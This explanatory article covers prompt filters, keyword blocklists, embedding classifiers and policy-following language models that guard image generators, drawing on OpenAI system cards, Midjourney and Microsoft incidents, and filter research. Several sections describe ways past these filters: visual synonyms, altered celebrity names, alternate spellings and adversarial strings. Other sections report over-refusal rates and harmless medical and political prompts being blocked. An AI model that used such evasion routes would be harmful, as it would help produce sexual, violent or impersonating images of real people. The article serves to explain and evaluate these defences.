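# Prompt filters and prompt rewriting as safety layers for image generators

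## From prompt to image, and where safety checks sit

An image generator is a computer model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer one to the public have a content policy, which usually forbids sexual, violent and hateful images and some images of real people. They enforce it with checks around the model. Two kinds of check act before the model draws anything. A prompt filter reads the prompt and allows or blocks it, while prompt rewriting edits the prompt before passing it to the model. Often there is also an output check, which inspects the finished image before the user sees it. This check is a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories.

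### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a user asks for "an orange cat dancing to calypso music". This sample prompt comes from the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes the risks and safeguards of DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time.

An image model cannot work on letters directly, so a text encoder, usually a separate neural network, first splits the prompt into short pieces and converts them into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A request for a ginger kitten moving to a steel band would get a list similar to that of the original prompt, although the two share hardly any words.

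The image model generates a picture from the embedding. In a diffusion model, the type behind DALL·E 3, the picture begins as random noise, like the screen of an untuned television. The model removes a little of the noise at each step, and the embedding steers it towards shapes and colours that fit the text, until a cat appears. Different starting noise produces a different cat. The prompt specifies the cat's colour and the kind of music, and the model fills in everything else (the floor, the light, whether anybody else is in the room) from patterns in its training images. The same prompt can therefore produce an acceptable picture on one run and an unacceptable one on the next.

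ChatGPT added another step, in which GPT-4, the language model that held the conversation, wrote the prompt for DALL·E 3. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 to add detail to vague requests, so if a user typed only "a cat dancing to music", it might send DALL·E 3 several sentences. The two models were separate and ordinary text passed between them, so OpenAI could inspect, edit or stop that text.

OpenAI changed this design in March 2025 with its next generator, 4o image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the generator is built into the chat model itself. It is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from the ones before, much as a language model produces a sentence. It can draw on the chat model's knowledge, and it can take images as input and transform them. The chat model still calls an image tool, so a filter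 can still intervene at that point. But the result no longer depends on the prompt alone. When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a change, the photograph may matter more than the text, and a filter that reads only text will miss it.

### Where a check can act

Leaving aside what the developer removes from the training data, there are four main places to intervene.

- **Before rewriting.** A filter reads the user's own words. It may be a blocklist, which blocks listed words or phrases, or a prompt classifier, in which a trained model judges whether the prompt breaks policy. DALL·E 3 had both. The chat model can also decline at this stage.
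- **During rewriting.** The language model that writes the final prompt can leave out or replace whatever the policy forbids, as GPT-4 did with the names of public figures. A filter can then read the new version as well.
- **On the embedding.** A check can compare the prompt's numbers with those of forbidden concepts, or shift them away from those concepts before the image model starts. Because similar meanings have similar embeddings, such a check depends less on exact wording. It needs access to the inside of the generator, which a developer who merely rents the model over the internet does not have. OpenAI's published lists of safeguards, from DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT Images 2.5, include nothing of this kind.
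- **On the finished image.** An output check has the actual picture to judge, at the price of having to generate it first.

When DALL·E 3's output check detected a "racy" image (OpenAI's word for nudity and sexual content), the system could resubmit the prompt unchanged, with a special setting that let the classifier steer the diffusion process away from such images. OpenAI built this for borderline cases in which the user hadn't asked for anything sexual. With the launch version, the rate of racy images on a deliberately difficult set of prompts dropped to 0.7%.

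Blocking and refusing both leave the user without an image. Blocking means that a check stops the request or withholds the finished picture. In a refusal, the chat model itself declines to start the generator. Rewriting alters the request and lets it go ahead, so the user gets a picture, though perhaps not the one they wanted. OpenAI uses these terms more loosely. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, "upstream refusals" include requests that a separate policy check stops before they reach the image model.

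### Measuring a check

Two numbers describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of harmful cases the check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it stops by mistake.

recall = harmful cases caught ÷ all harmful cases

false-positive rate = harmless cases blocked ÷ all harmless cases

A filter might receive 1,000 prompts, of which 50 would lead to a violating image (one that breaks the policy) and 950 would not. If it blocks 40 of the 50 and 19 of the 950, its recall is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 19 ÷ 950, or 2%. About a third of its blocks, 19 of 59, affect people who asked for nothing wrong. The share of mistaken blocks rises as harmful prompts become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would make 4 correct blocks and about 20 mistaken ones.

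For DALL·E 2, the 2022 predecessor of DALL·E 3, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that fewer than 0.05% of the images users had downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Volume has grown a great deal since then, and people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If each image took one request, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 40 million mistaken blocks a week.

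A developer can sometimes improve a safety check's recall or false-positive rate without making the other much worse. The first version of DALL·E 3's output check for racy images had a recall of 88.9% and a false-positive rate of 22.3% on one of OpenAI's test sets. Better training settings and cleaner training data cut the false-positive rate to 10.4%, while recall fell only to 88.1%.

Each added safety layer makes its own mistakes. For 4o image generation, OpenAI collected thousands of conversations from red teamers, testers whose job is to get round the safeguards, and ran them with and without refusals by the chat model. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding violating images and 0.941 for allowing permitted requests. Refusals raised the first score to 0.971 and lowered the second to 0.856. On prompts that reflected real-world use, refusals raised the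 first score only from 0.929 to 0.932 and lowered the second only from 0.996 to 0.993. Over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, seems to have occurred mainly in conversations that already looked suspicious.

The score for avoiding violating images counts a prompt that happens to produce a harmless picture as a success, even if no check did anything, so it does not measure recall.

### The policy concerns the picture, the filter has the text

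A prompt filter has to forecast. The policy is about what the image shows, and at the moment of filtering there is no image.

OpenAI ran into this gap while building the output check for DALL·E 3, an image classifier. To label the large number of images it needed, the company ran a text moderation tool over their prompts and marked each image safe or unsafe based on its prompt. OpenAI found these labels unreliable because prompts flagged as unsafe could still generate safe images. It then cleaned the labels using a Microsoft service that examines the images themselves. The classifier's recall on images from early users rose from 83.0% to 89.8%, and its false-positive rate on another test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. These gains don't measure how a prompt filter performs, but they give some idea of how much error comes from judging an image by its prompt.

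Harmless prompts can also produce unwanted images. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images from a prompt about someone "enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park", which no sensible text filter would have blocked. The same version sometimes drew recognisable public figures in response to a phrase as general as "a famous pop-star".

In those cases the user meant no harm, but a user who wants a forbidden picture can exploit the same gap by describing it in innocent words. OpenAI's testers found that they could get past early versions of the DALL·E 3 system with visual synonyms, harmless words for something that looks like a blocked thing, such as "red liquid" for blood. The company saw this as a weakness of input classifiers in particular and a reason to use several layers. Whether some other requests are harmful depends on facts that appear in neither the words nor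 the picture, such as who is shown or what the user plans to do with the image.

A "harmful case" in the recall formula can mean a prompt that asks for something forbidden or a prompt that actually yields it. The two sets differ widely. Even among images from prompts that OpenAI designed to produce violations, only 22% broke the policy in the standard mode of its April 2026 model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) defines recall as the share of violating images that either the prompt check or the image check caught. The company also reported moving away from matching content against a list of categories and towards judging the risk of a harmful output. By that standard, blocking a prompt that sounds harmful but would have produced a harmless image is a mistake, though a provider that wants to stop the request itself would count it as a success.

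### From DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT Images 2.6

OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022 and opened a beta in July. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the company had removed the most explicit content from the training data, and the system would not generate an image if its filters identified a possible violation in the text prompt or an uploaded picture. OpenAI also used automated and human monitoring to supplement the filters.

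In October 2023, DALL·E 3 kept text classifiers and blocklists and added a language model that could refuse or rewrite prompts before they reached the generator. It also had image classifiers to check the generated images. OpenAI loosened its broadest training data filters, which had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, and relied on narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexual content.

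The 2025 design for 4o image generation had three main stages. The chat model could refuse a request, the system could block the prompt after the chat model called the image tool, and it could also block the output. Output blocking included a new reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies to images. OpenAI did not list prompt rewriting among the safeguards. Rewriting returned in another form in April 2026 with the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, for which OpenAI trained the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. By then, a similar reasoning model also checked the text and images going into the generator. In September, OpenAI said that a large language model carried out the first check for ChatGPT Images 2.5, whereas in its April system card it had attributed that check to classifiers.

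Most of the earlier products have been shut down or soon will be. The technology news site Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI removed both DALL·E models from its API, the interface that lets other developers' software call a model, on May 12, 2026. The last version in ChatGPT was due to end on August 30, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. OpenAI has also set shutdown dates for several later image models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, but not for 2.5 or 2.6, whose release dates appear in OpenAI's *Changelog*. Measurements of DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3 therefore describe retired systems, though their successors still filter requests and check finished images.

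| Product | Introduced | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 (preview) | Removed from the API in May 2026 |
| DALL·E 3 | October 2023 | Removed from the API in May 2026; end in ChatGPT set for August 30, 2026 |
| 4o image generation | March 2025 | Newer models have taken its place in ChatGPT |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | December 2025 | API shutdown set for December 1, 2026 |
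| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | In the API until February 10, 2027 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | In service |
| ChatGPT Images 2.6 | November 2026 | In service; OpenAI's newest image model |

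## Keyword blocklists

A blocklist is the simplest kind of prompt filter. It consists of a list of words and phrases and a rule for finding them in a prompt, so it needs no trained model.

### How the matching works

A typical program takes four steps:

1. It normalises the text, for instance by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and accents, so that "Murder!" and "murder" become the same string.
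2. It splits the text into words. If the list contains phrases, it also forms sequences of neighbouring words.
3. It looks up each word and phrase in the list.
4. It blocks the prompt if it finds a match and otherwise lets it through.

The filter blocks a prompt whenever its normalised text contains at least one word or phrase on the list, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

The designer still has to decide what counts as a match. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list that contains "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered". Whole-word matching misses this prompt unless the list also includes "murdered" or the program reduces words to their stems. Substring matching, which looks for the listed letters anywhere in the text, catches it. But it also finds listed words inside unrelated ones, so a list containing "gun" would block the prompt "a glass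 of burgundy".

### Why providers use lists

Blocklists are fast and need almost no computing power. With a suitable index, looking up a word takes about as long in a list of 100,000 entries as in a list of 100. For comparison, the language model that Liu and colleagues tested as a prompt filter had 7 billion parameters and took 0.383 seconds per prompt.

A blocklist is also predictable, since the same prompt always gets the same result, and the provider can see which entry caused it. In 2023, Midjourney told users which word was blocked. When a reporter asked for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse, the reply began "The word 'abortion' is banned", according to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023). DALL·E 2 refused the same request with only a general reference to its content policy. Naming the word helps users who meant no harm, but it also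 shows others which word to avoid.

Perhaps the main attraction of blocklists is that a provider can add an entry within hours, without training anything. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that the proper remedy was to correct the training data, which is slow and expensive. He said companies instead choose the cheapest and quickest option and "lock down the prompts."

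Blocklists work best for names, because a name picks out a particular person, brand or character and has few synonyms. After an early version of DALL·E 3 drew public figures, OpenAI extended its blocklist of their names. It also kept a list of living artists to block requests for pictures in their styles. On 500 synthetic prompts that asked for public figures, the share of images showing one fell from 2.5% to zero. That result is for the whole system, which also included refusals, prompt rewriting and an output check. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the blocklist alone.

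*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measurement, using 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of harmful or legally risky content. The researchers added different filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image model, and generated two images per prompt. They counted a prompt as successful if a detector flagged at least one image. Averaged over the categories, 79.0% of prompts succeeded without a filter and 11.9% with a keyword list. The table gives the success rates for six of the categories.

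| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Trained text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Weapons and conflicts | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% |

The list did far better than the classifier on logos and cartoon characters. The classifier was not designed to detect copyright problems, while a list only has to contain the right names.

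These results overstate how well the list works, however. Zhang and colleagues wrote it specifically for this collection of prompts, after finding that existing lists did not cover the collection's range of risks. They had also used a language model to polish the prompts so that the harmful meaning was clear. The collection contains no harmless prompts, so the test could not measure how many innocent requests the list would block. When the researchers used an automated method to replace listed words with invented strings, the model protected by the list again produced risky images at a high rate in several categories.

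### What a list misses

A blocklist catches only the wording that someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues tested substring matching with a list of 578 harmful concepts. They wrote harmful prompts around those concepts, paired each with a harmless counterpart, and found that matching classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. When they replaced the listed concepts with synonyms, accuracy fell to 54.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The harmless prompts were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the harmful ones, and recall must have fallen by about 51 percentage points. Some of the remaining matches occurred only because a synonym for one listed concept happened to be on the list too.

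With a second list, which had 145 concepts, the filter was 48.2% accurate on synonyms. Accuracy below 50% on a balanced test means that the filter blocked a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

A thesaurus could supply many of the synonyms missing from a blocklist. Visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood, are harder to deal with because a thesaurus does not contain them. The 2022 DALL·E 2 system card, by Mishkin and colleagues, gives ketchup as another substitute for blood.

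Adding "ketchup" to the blocklist would block prompts for hot dogs, diners and much food advertising, but leaving it off lets through prompts that use ketchup to depict blood. The word is harmless in nearly every prompt, and only the rest of the scene makes it look like blood. Mishkin and colleagues concluded that an effective filter would have to learn from the images that prompts lead to, as well as from explicit language. That requires a prompt classifier, because a keyword list can't represent a scene.

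Blocking names has a similar weakness. OpenAI's testers got DALL·E 3 to generate recognisable public figures by using key words that suggested the person without naming them.

### What a list blocks by mistake

In 2022, an early user of DALL·E 2 got a policy warning after asking for a picture in the style of the painter Camille Pissarro. "Moby Dick" set off the same warning. The user wasn't told why, but both names contain a vulgar word. Whole-word matching would have ignored the first four letters of "Pissarro", but "Dick" is a word in its own right, so a filter would need context to distinguish the whale's name from the insult.

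More careful matching does not stop a blocklist from rejecting harmless prompts when the user did mean the listed word. This most often affects medical prompts, which can name the same body parts as pornographic ones.

### Midjourney's banned words, 2023

By February 2023, Midjourney had blocked terms for the reproductive system, including "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and "sperm". It still allowed "liver" and "kidney". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which relied on reporting by MIT Technology Review, described the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory images. The ban affected Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst who wanted a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. A reporter for The Intercept later found that "condom" and "speculum" were also blocked, while "stethoscope" produced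 drawings of an antique instrument.

The list blocked many harmless requests and didn't reliably stop the images it was meant to prevent. Rockwell got past it with an alternative spelling of a blocked medical phrase, and the resulting pictures showed nudity and injuries unrelated to any treatment. The reporter described an abortion without using the word and received a sexualised, grotesque image of a girl. Neither had asked for such content. Howe suspected that the sexual content reflected pornography in the training data. If he was right, the list only hid a fault in the model, and anyone who happened to use an unlisted word would encounter it.

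Midjourney also used blocklists for political content. After fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread online in March 2023, the company blocked the word "arrest", which has many legitimate uses. It also blocked Chinese president Xi Jinping, but not Trump or Joe Biden, and users quoted in PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) objected to the difference. The letters "xi" also spell the name of a Greek letter, and Boucher, a paying user with experience in content moderation, complained that they were enough to trigger the warning.

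Midjourney replaced the list later that spring, when it introduced version 5.1 of its generator. The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system* reports that an AI moderator quickly scanned each prompt, taking account of context. If it rejected a prompt, the user could appeal to a more powerful model. The second check was expensive, so Midjourney allowed only 25 unsuccessful appeals a day. The company hoped that innocent prompts would have an "almost 100% chance" of getting through, but its announcement contained no measurements.

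Blocking by name returned when Midjourney stopped making images of Biden and Trump before the US presidential election of November 2024. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reported that the company's chief executive, David Holz, told users he did not "really care about political speech". Associated Press' *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* reported that journalists who requested a picture of the two men shaking hands on a beach received the warning "Banned Prompt Detected". A second attempt triggered an abuse alert. Holz called the measure temporary and did not explain how it worked, so the message may have come from a word list or from the AI moderator.

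### Microsoft's image tools, 2024

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members used Microsoft Designer, an image tool based on DALL·E 3. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that 4chan users treated bypassing the filters as a game, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer produced the Swift images, but it strengthened the tool's safeguards.

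Microsoft's Designer already blocked celebrities' names. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reports that the tool refused a request for a well-known actress by her ordinary name but drew suggestive images of her when 404 Media's testers altered the name. Users also described sexual scenes without using sexual terms. The list therefore stopped obvious requests for celebrities but failed against people willing to try a few variations.

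Microsoft's changes included stronger filtering of prompt text, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, and the known workarounds stopped working. Users on 4chan soon wrote that they had found others, though Neowin did not verify this. VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* reported that critics such as Neil Turkewitz, a former recording-industry executive, feared the new restrictions would protect celebrities and leave less famous people exposed. Name lists can do little to protect private people, because a provider can list a few thousand public figures but doesn't know the name of everyone else who might be targeted, and many private people share their names with thousands of others.

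Six weeks later, Microsoft blocked more phrases. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had warned the company in December 2023 about violent and sexual images from its tools. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that he wrote to US regulators and Microsoft's board on March 6, 2024. Within days, Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was refusing prompts with "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also blocked at least one misspelling, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

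The first two phrases are everyday political labels. Microsoft seems to have blocked them because of what the model drew, which reportedly included demons about to eat an infant. But the block also stopped somebody who only wanted a picture of a "pro choice person". Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* quotes Copilot's warning that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake". A request for children with assault rifles got a different reply, about ethical principles, so the language model had probably declined that one itself.

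Much of what Jones had complained about remained possible. CNBC could still generate car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and a plain request for an accident produced women in lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that copyrighted characters were also still available. Windows Central's writer saw Copilot refuse to draw an accident scene, then draw one when the request was reworded but kept the same key words. A blocklist would have treated both requests the same way, so some other part of the system, perhaps the language model, must have caused the different results.

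## Classifiers that judge the meaning of a prompt

A prompt classifier can block a harmful request that contains no blocklisted word, because it uses a trained model to assess the meaning of the whole prompt. Developers build these filters in three main ways. They can score the text for categories of harm, compare the prompt's embedding with those of forbidden concepts, or give the prompt to a large language model along with a written policy.

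### Scoring the text

The simplest design takes the user's text as input and runs it through a small language model that a developer has trained on labelled examples. The model splits the text into pieces, condenses them into one list of numbers and computes a raw score, z, for each category of harm. A standard formula turns the raw score into a value between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The filter blocks the prompt if any score exceeds the threshold for its category. A prompt about a stabbing might score 0.93 for violence and 0.02 for sexual content, so a filter with a violence threshold of 0.5 would block it.

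Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested two classifiers of this kind. The NSFW Text Classifier, a free model from 2022, produces a single score for unsafe content. OpenAI's Moderation API, a general service for checking text, scores many categories separately. The test used 2,216 harmful prompts from the T2I-RiskyPrompt collection and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions. The free model flagged 71.6% of the harmful prompts and 15.6% of the harmless ones, while the Moderation API flagged 30.0% and 0.2%. The Moderation API may have missed so many harmful prompts partly because the collection includes requests for logos and cartoon characters, which a general moderation service has little reason to flag.

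Text classifiers can also react to style. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite every prompt in five English dialects, then translated the results back to check that the meaning was unchanged. One harmless prompt described an unmade bed with an open laptop on it. The NSFW Text Classifier scored it 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English, which was high enough to block it. Across all harmless prompts, the classifier's false-positive rate rose from 15.6% to 32.4% for African American English and 43.8% for Chicano English, though it fell for Jamaican English. The Moderation API instead missed more harmful prompts, with recall dropping by 4.6 percentage points for Jamaican English and 3.1 for African American English.

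These errors seem to come from the training data. Kim and colleagues trained a similar model on standard English alone, and its false-positive rate for the dialects differed from that for standard English by 11.5 points on average. Replacing 1% of the training examples with dialect prompts nearly closed the gap. Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the errors, because random typing mistakes that shifted the prompts' embeddings by the same amount changed the free classifier's false-positive rate by less than half a point. The exact figures are uncertain because no native speakers checked the machine-made dialect prompts, but the remedy seems to need little dialect data.

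A text classifier works separately from the image generator, so the two can interpret the same prompt differently. The classifier may not flag a string of odd characters, even though the generator's text encoder gives it almost the same embedding as a forbidden word. Automated attacks exploit this difference.

### Comparing embeddings: Latent Guard

Latent Guard, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, avoids that mismatch by working on the embedding that the image model uses. As with a blocklist, the provider supplies a list of forbidden concepts, but the filter checks prompts for the meaning of each concept, whatever words express it.

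Simply comparing the embedding of a prompt with that of a concept works badly, because most of the words in a prompt have nothing to do with the concept. Liu and colleagues tried this with CLIP, the text encoder in several versions of Stable Diffusion. It classified only 62.8% of prompts correctly even when the harmful ones contained the listed word. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer on top of the encoder, which handles each pair of prompt and concept as follows:

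1. The text encoder converts both into embeddings, with a separate list of numbers for each word or part of a word.
2. The added layer works out how relevant each part of the prompt is to the concept. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should fall on "murdered".
3. The layer combines the parts of the prompt, according to those weights, into a single list of numbers, p. It also converts the concept into a list of the same length, c.
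4. The filter measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.
5. If the similarity to at least one concept on the list exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the prompt.

In symbols, the filter blocks a prompt when, for any listed concept,

(p · c) ÷ (|p| × |c|) > threshold

The weights in step 2 come from attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other. These weights depend on the concept, so the same prompt gets a different list p for each concept.

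**Training.** Liu and colleagues had a language model write about 32,500 prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then rewrite each one to remove the harm while keeping the rest. "A man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". They then trained the added layer by contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. For the concept "murder", the match is the prompt about the murder. The items to push away are the version with the kiss and all the other prompts in the same training batch, harmful or not. The usual form of the quantity that such training minimises is

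loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the concept's similarity to its match, each s⁻ is its similarity to one of the other prompts, and τ is a constant. The loss is small only if s⁺ is well above every s⁻.

The harmless versions are essential because they share most of their wording with the harmful ones, so the layer can tell them apart only by the words that carry the harm. When Liu and colleagues left the harmless prompts out of the training, the AUC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

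Training the layer took about half an hour on a single graphics card and left the text encoder unchanged. The provider can then add a concept to the list of blocked concepts without retraining. To block the name of a newly elected president, for example, it runs the name through the encoder and the layer once and stores the result. Liu and colleagues tested the layer on 145 concepts that were not in its training data, and accuracy was almost the same as for the concepts it was trained on. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond.

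A flexible list can still be incomplete. On Unsafe Diffusion, a collection of prompts from other researchers, Latent Guard's accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with a random half of it and 54.8% with a tenth.

### Results for explicit wording, synonyms and adversarial wording

Liu and colleagues ran Latent Guard on the same explicit and synonym tests as word matching. They added a third test, which replaced the listed concept with a machine-made string of text that the encoder treats much like the original word. The table shows the share of prompts each filter classified correctly.

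| Filter | Explicit wording | Synonyms | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Latent Guard ranked explicitly worded prompts better than its accuracy suggests. Its AUC on them was 0.985, so a harmful prompt almost always scored higher than a harmless one. But the researchers used a single threshold for all the tests, and a threshold that suits synonyms is probably a little too strict or too lax for explicit wording.

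Replacing harmful words with synonyms lowered Latent Guard's accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with almost 26 for word matching. This is Latent Guard's clearest advantage, although the test covered only an easy form of paraphrase. The synonyms were themselves harmful terms, such as "brutalization" for physical abuse, and none were visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood.

Adversarial wording lowered accuracy about as much as synonyms did. The language model did better here, perhaps because a meaningless string in the middle of a sentence is suspicious in itself. Latent Guard's result also depended on the encoder. When Liu and colleagues trained it on Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder, accuracy on adversarial wording was only 70.2%.

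All these prompts came from one language model, which wrote each as a single sentence of at most 20 words. Real prompts are more varied, and later tests by other groups were less favourable. At its default threshold, Latent Guard caught 37.3% of the harmful prompts in the standard English test by Kim and colleagues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 5% of harmless prompts. At that setting, Latent Guard caught between 40% and 43% of prompts for nudity and violence, depending on the image generator. It caught more than half of the prompts in some adversarial collections, but only 20% to 25% of the nudity prompts in I2P, whose prompts come from online communities and often ask for unsafe images indirectly.

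### Later filters that use the embedding

More recent filters mostly drop the list of concepts and train a classifier directly on the embedding. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the embedding of the marker that the text encoder adds at the end of every prompt. The researchers found that this embedding, a list of 768 numbers, gathers information from all the words before the marker, so it can represent the whole prompt. A three-layer network converts it into a safety score, and the filter treats a prompt with a score of 0.5 or less as unsafe. The researchers trained the network on harmless image captions and on adversarial prompts that used either disguised language or machine-made strings.

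They compared SafeGuider with commercial moderation services and two open filters, the NSFW Text Classifier and GuardT2I. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the embedding back into ordinary words, which can reveal what an odd string means to the generator. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each filter missed and the share of ordinary photo captions it blocked.

| Filter | Missed: sexual prompts from I2P | Missed: adversarial prompts from P4D | Blocked: harmless captions |
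|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

SafeGuider's results are much better than Latent Guard's on similar collections of prompts, but the harmless prompts in its test were easy to classify. SafeGuider learned to separate web captions from attack prompts, and the test also used captions as the harmless examples, so it may partly have learned to recognize the style of a caption. People who use image generators often write long strings of artistic terms instead, and the test didn't measure how often SafeGuider blocks harmless prompts of this kind. Harder examples made a large difference for the filters that Li and colleagues tested. On harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, Latent Guard blocked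 about 15% and the NSFW Text Classifier blocked 38%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, ran a more demanding comparison. They generated 10,000 prompts by having a model describe real images, and included borderline but harmless ones. Their classifier averages the embeddings of all the words in a prompt and passes the result to a small network, which grades sexual and gory content from 0 to 5 and identifies five protected cartoon characters. Using the encoders of five recent image generators, the classifier graded sexual content correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts and raised false alarms on 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless ones. The better of two separate text classifiers graded 90.7% correctly and raised false alarms on 8.0%.

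The embedding classifier also added at most 16 million parameters, compared with 282 million for that text classifier. It can be so small because current generators use large language models as text encoders, so most of the interpretation of the prompt is done before the classifier runs. The training and test prompts came from the same process, though, and Wang and colleagues list resistance to adversarial rewording as future work.

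All of these classifiers need examples of harmful prompts. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, proposed a filter that learns from harmless ones alone. It places prompts in a curved space where harmless prompts lie close to a fixed centre, and it blocks any prompt whose distance from the centre exceeds a radius, R. Training has to find only this one number. It minimises

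½R² + (1 ÷ nν) × Σ max(0, distance − R)

where n is the number of training prompts. The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises harmless prompts that end up outside it. The constant ν sets the balance between them.

In principle, such a filter can catch a new kind of harm that nobody has labelled, but it could also block a harmless prompt just because it is unusual. It relies on an encoder that other researchers trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so the method as a whole still depends on examples of harm.

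An embedding filter is trained for one encoder, so a provider that switches to a generator with a different encoder usually has to retrain it. The filter is also limited to the information the encoder captures. If a harmless description leads to a forbidden picture only because of what the image model adds later, the embedding may contain little sign of it. Li and colleagues' own detector examines the image model's internal activity during the first 15 of 50 drawing steps, and it caught between 92% and 96% of harmful prompts at the same 5% false-positive rate. It is not a prompt filter, however, because it works only after image generation has started.

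### A language model with a written policy

In the third design, a large language model compares the prompt with a policy written in ordinary language and returns a verdict, sometimes after working through its reasons. The policy does much of what labelled examples do in training a classifier. For example, a rule could forbid realistic pictures of injured people but allow medical diagrams, and the model can apply it to wording that nobody anticipated.

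In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks a request, and a reasoning model guards the image tool. Both judge the meaning of the prompt. OpenAI trained the reasoning model to consider a prompt's intent as well as the content policies. The system analyses an uploaded photograph together with the requested edit.

Providers can extend such a system by writing a new rule. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI tested whether the model would produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological or chemical substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be useful. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological risk policy for images and had the reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. A conventional classifier would have needed a new set of labelled prompts. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that trained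 classifiers generalise poorly to risks outside their training data, while models that follow a policy need no retraining but depend on a carefully written policy.

This design can also go wrong if the rules are vague. A ban on "graphic violence" doesn't specify whether it covers a battle painting, a surgical illustration or a film poster, so two models may classify them differently. Like any separate text classifier, the language model may also interpret a prompt differently from the image generator, although building the generator into the chat model probably reduces that difference.

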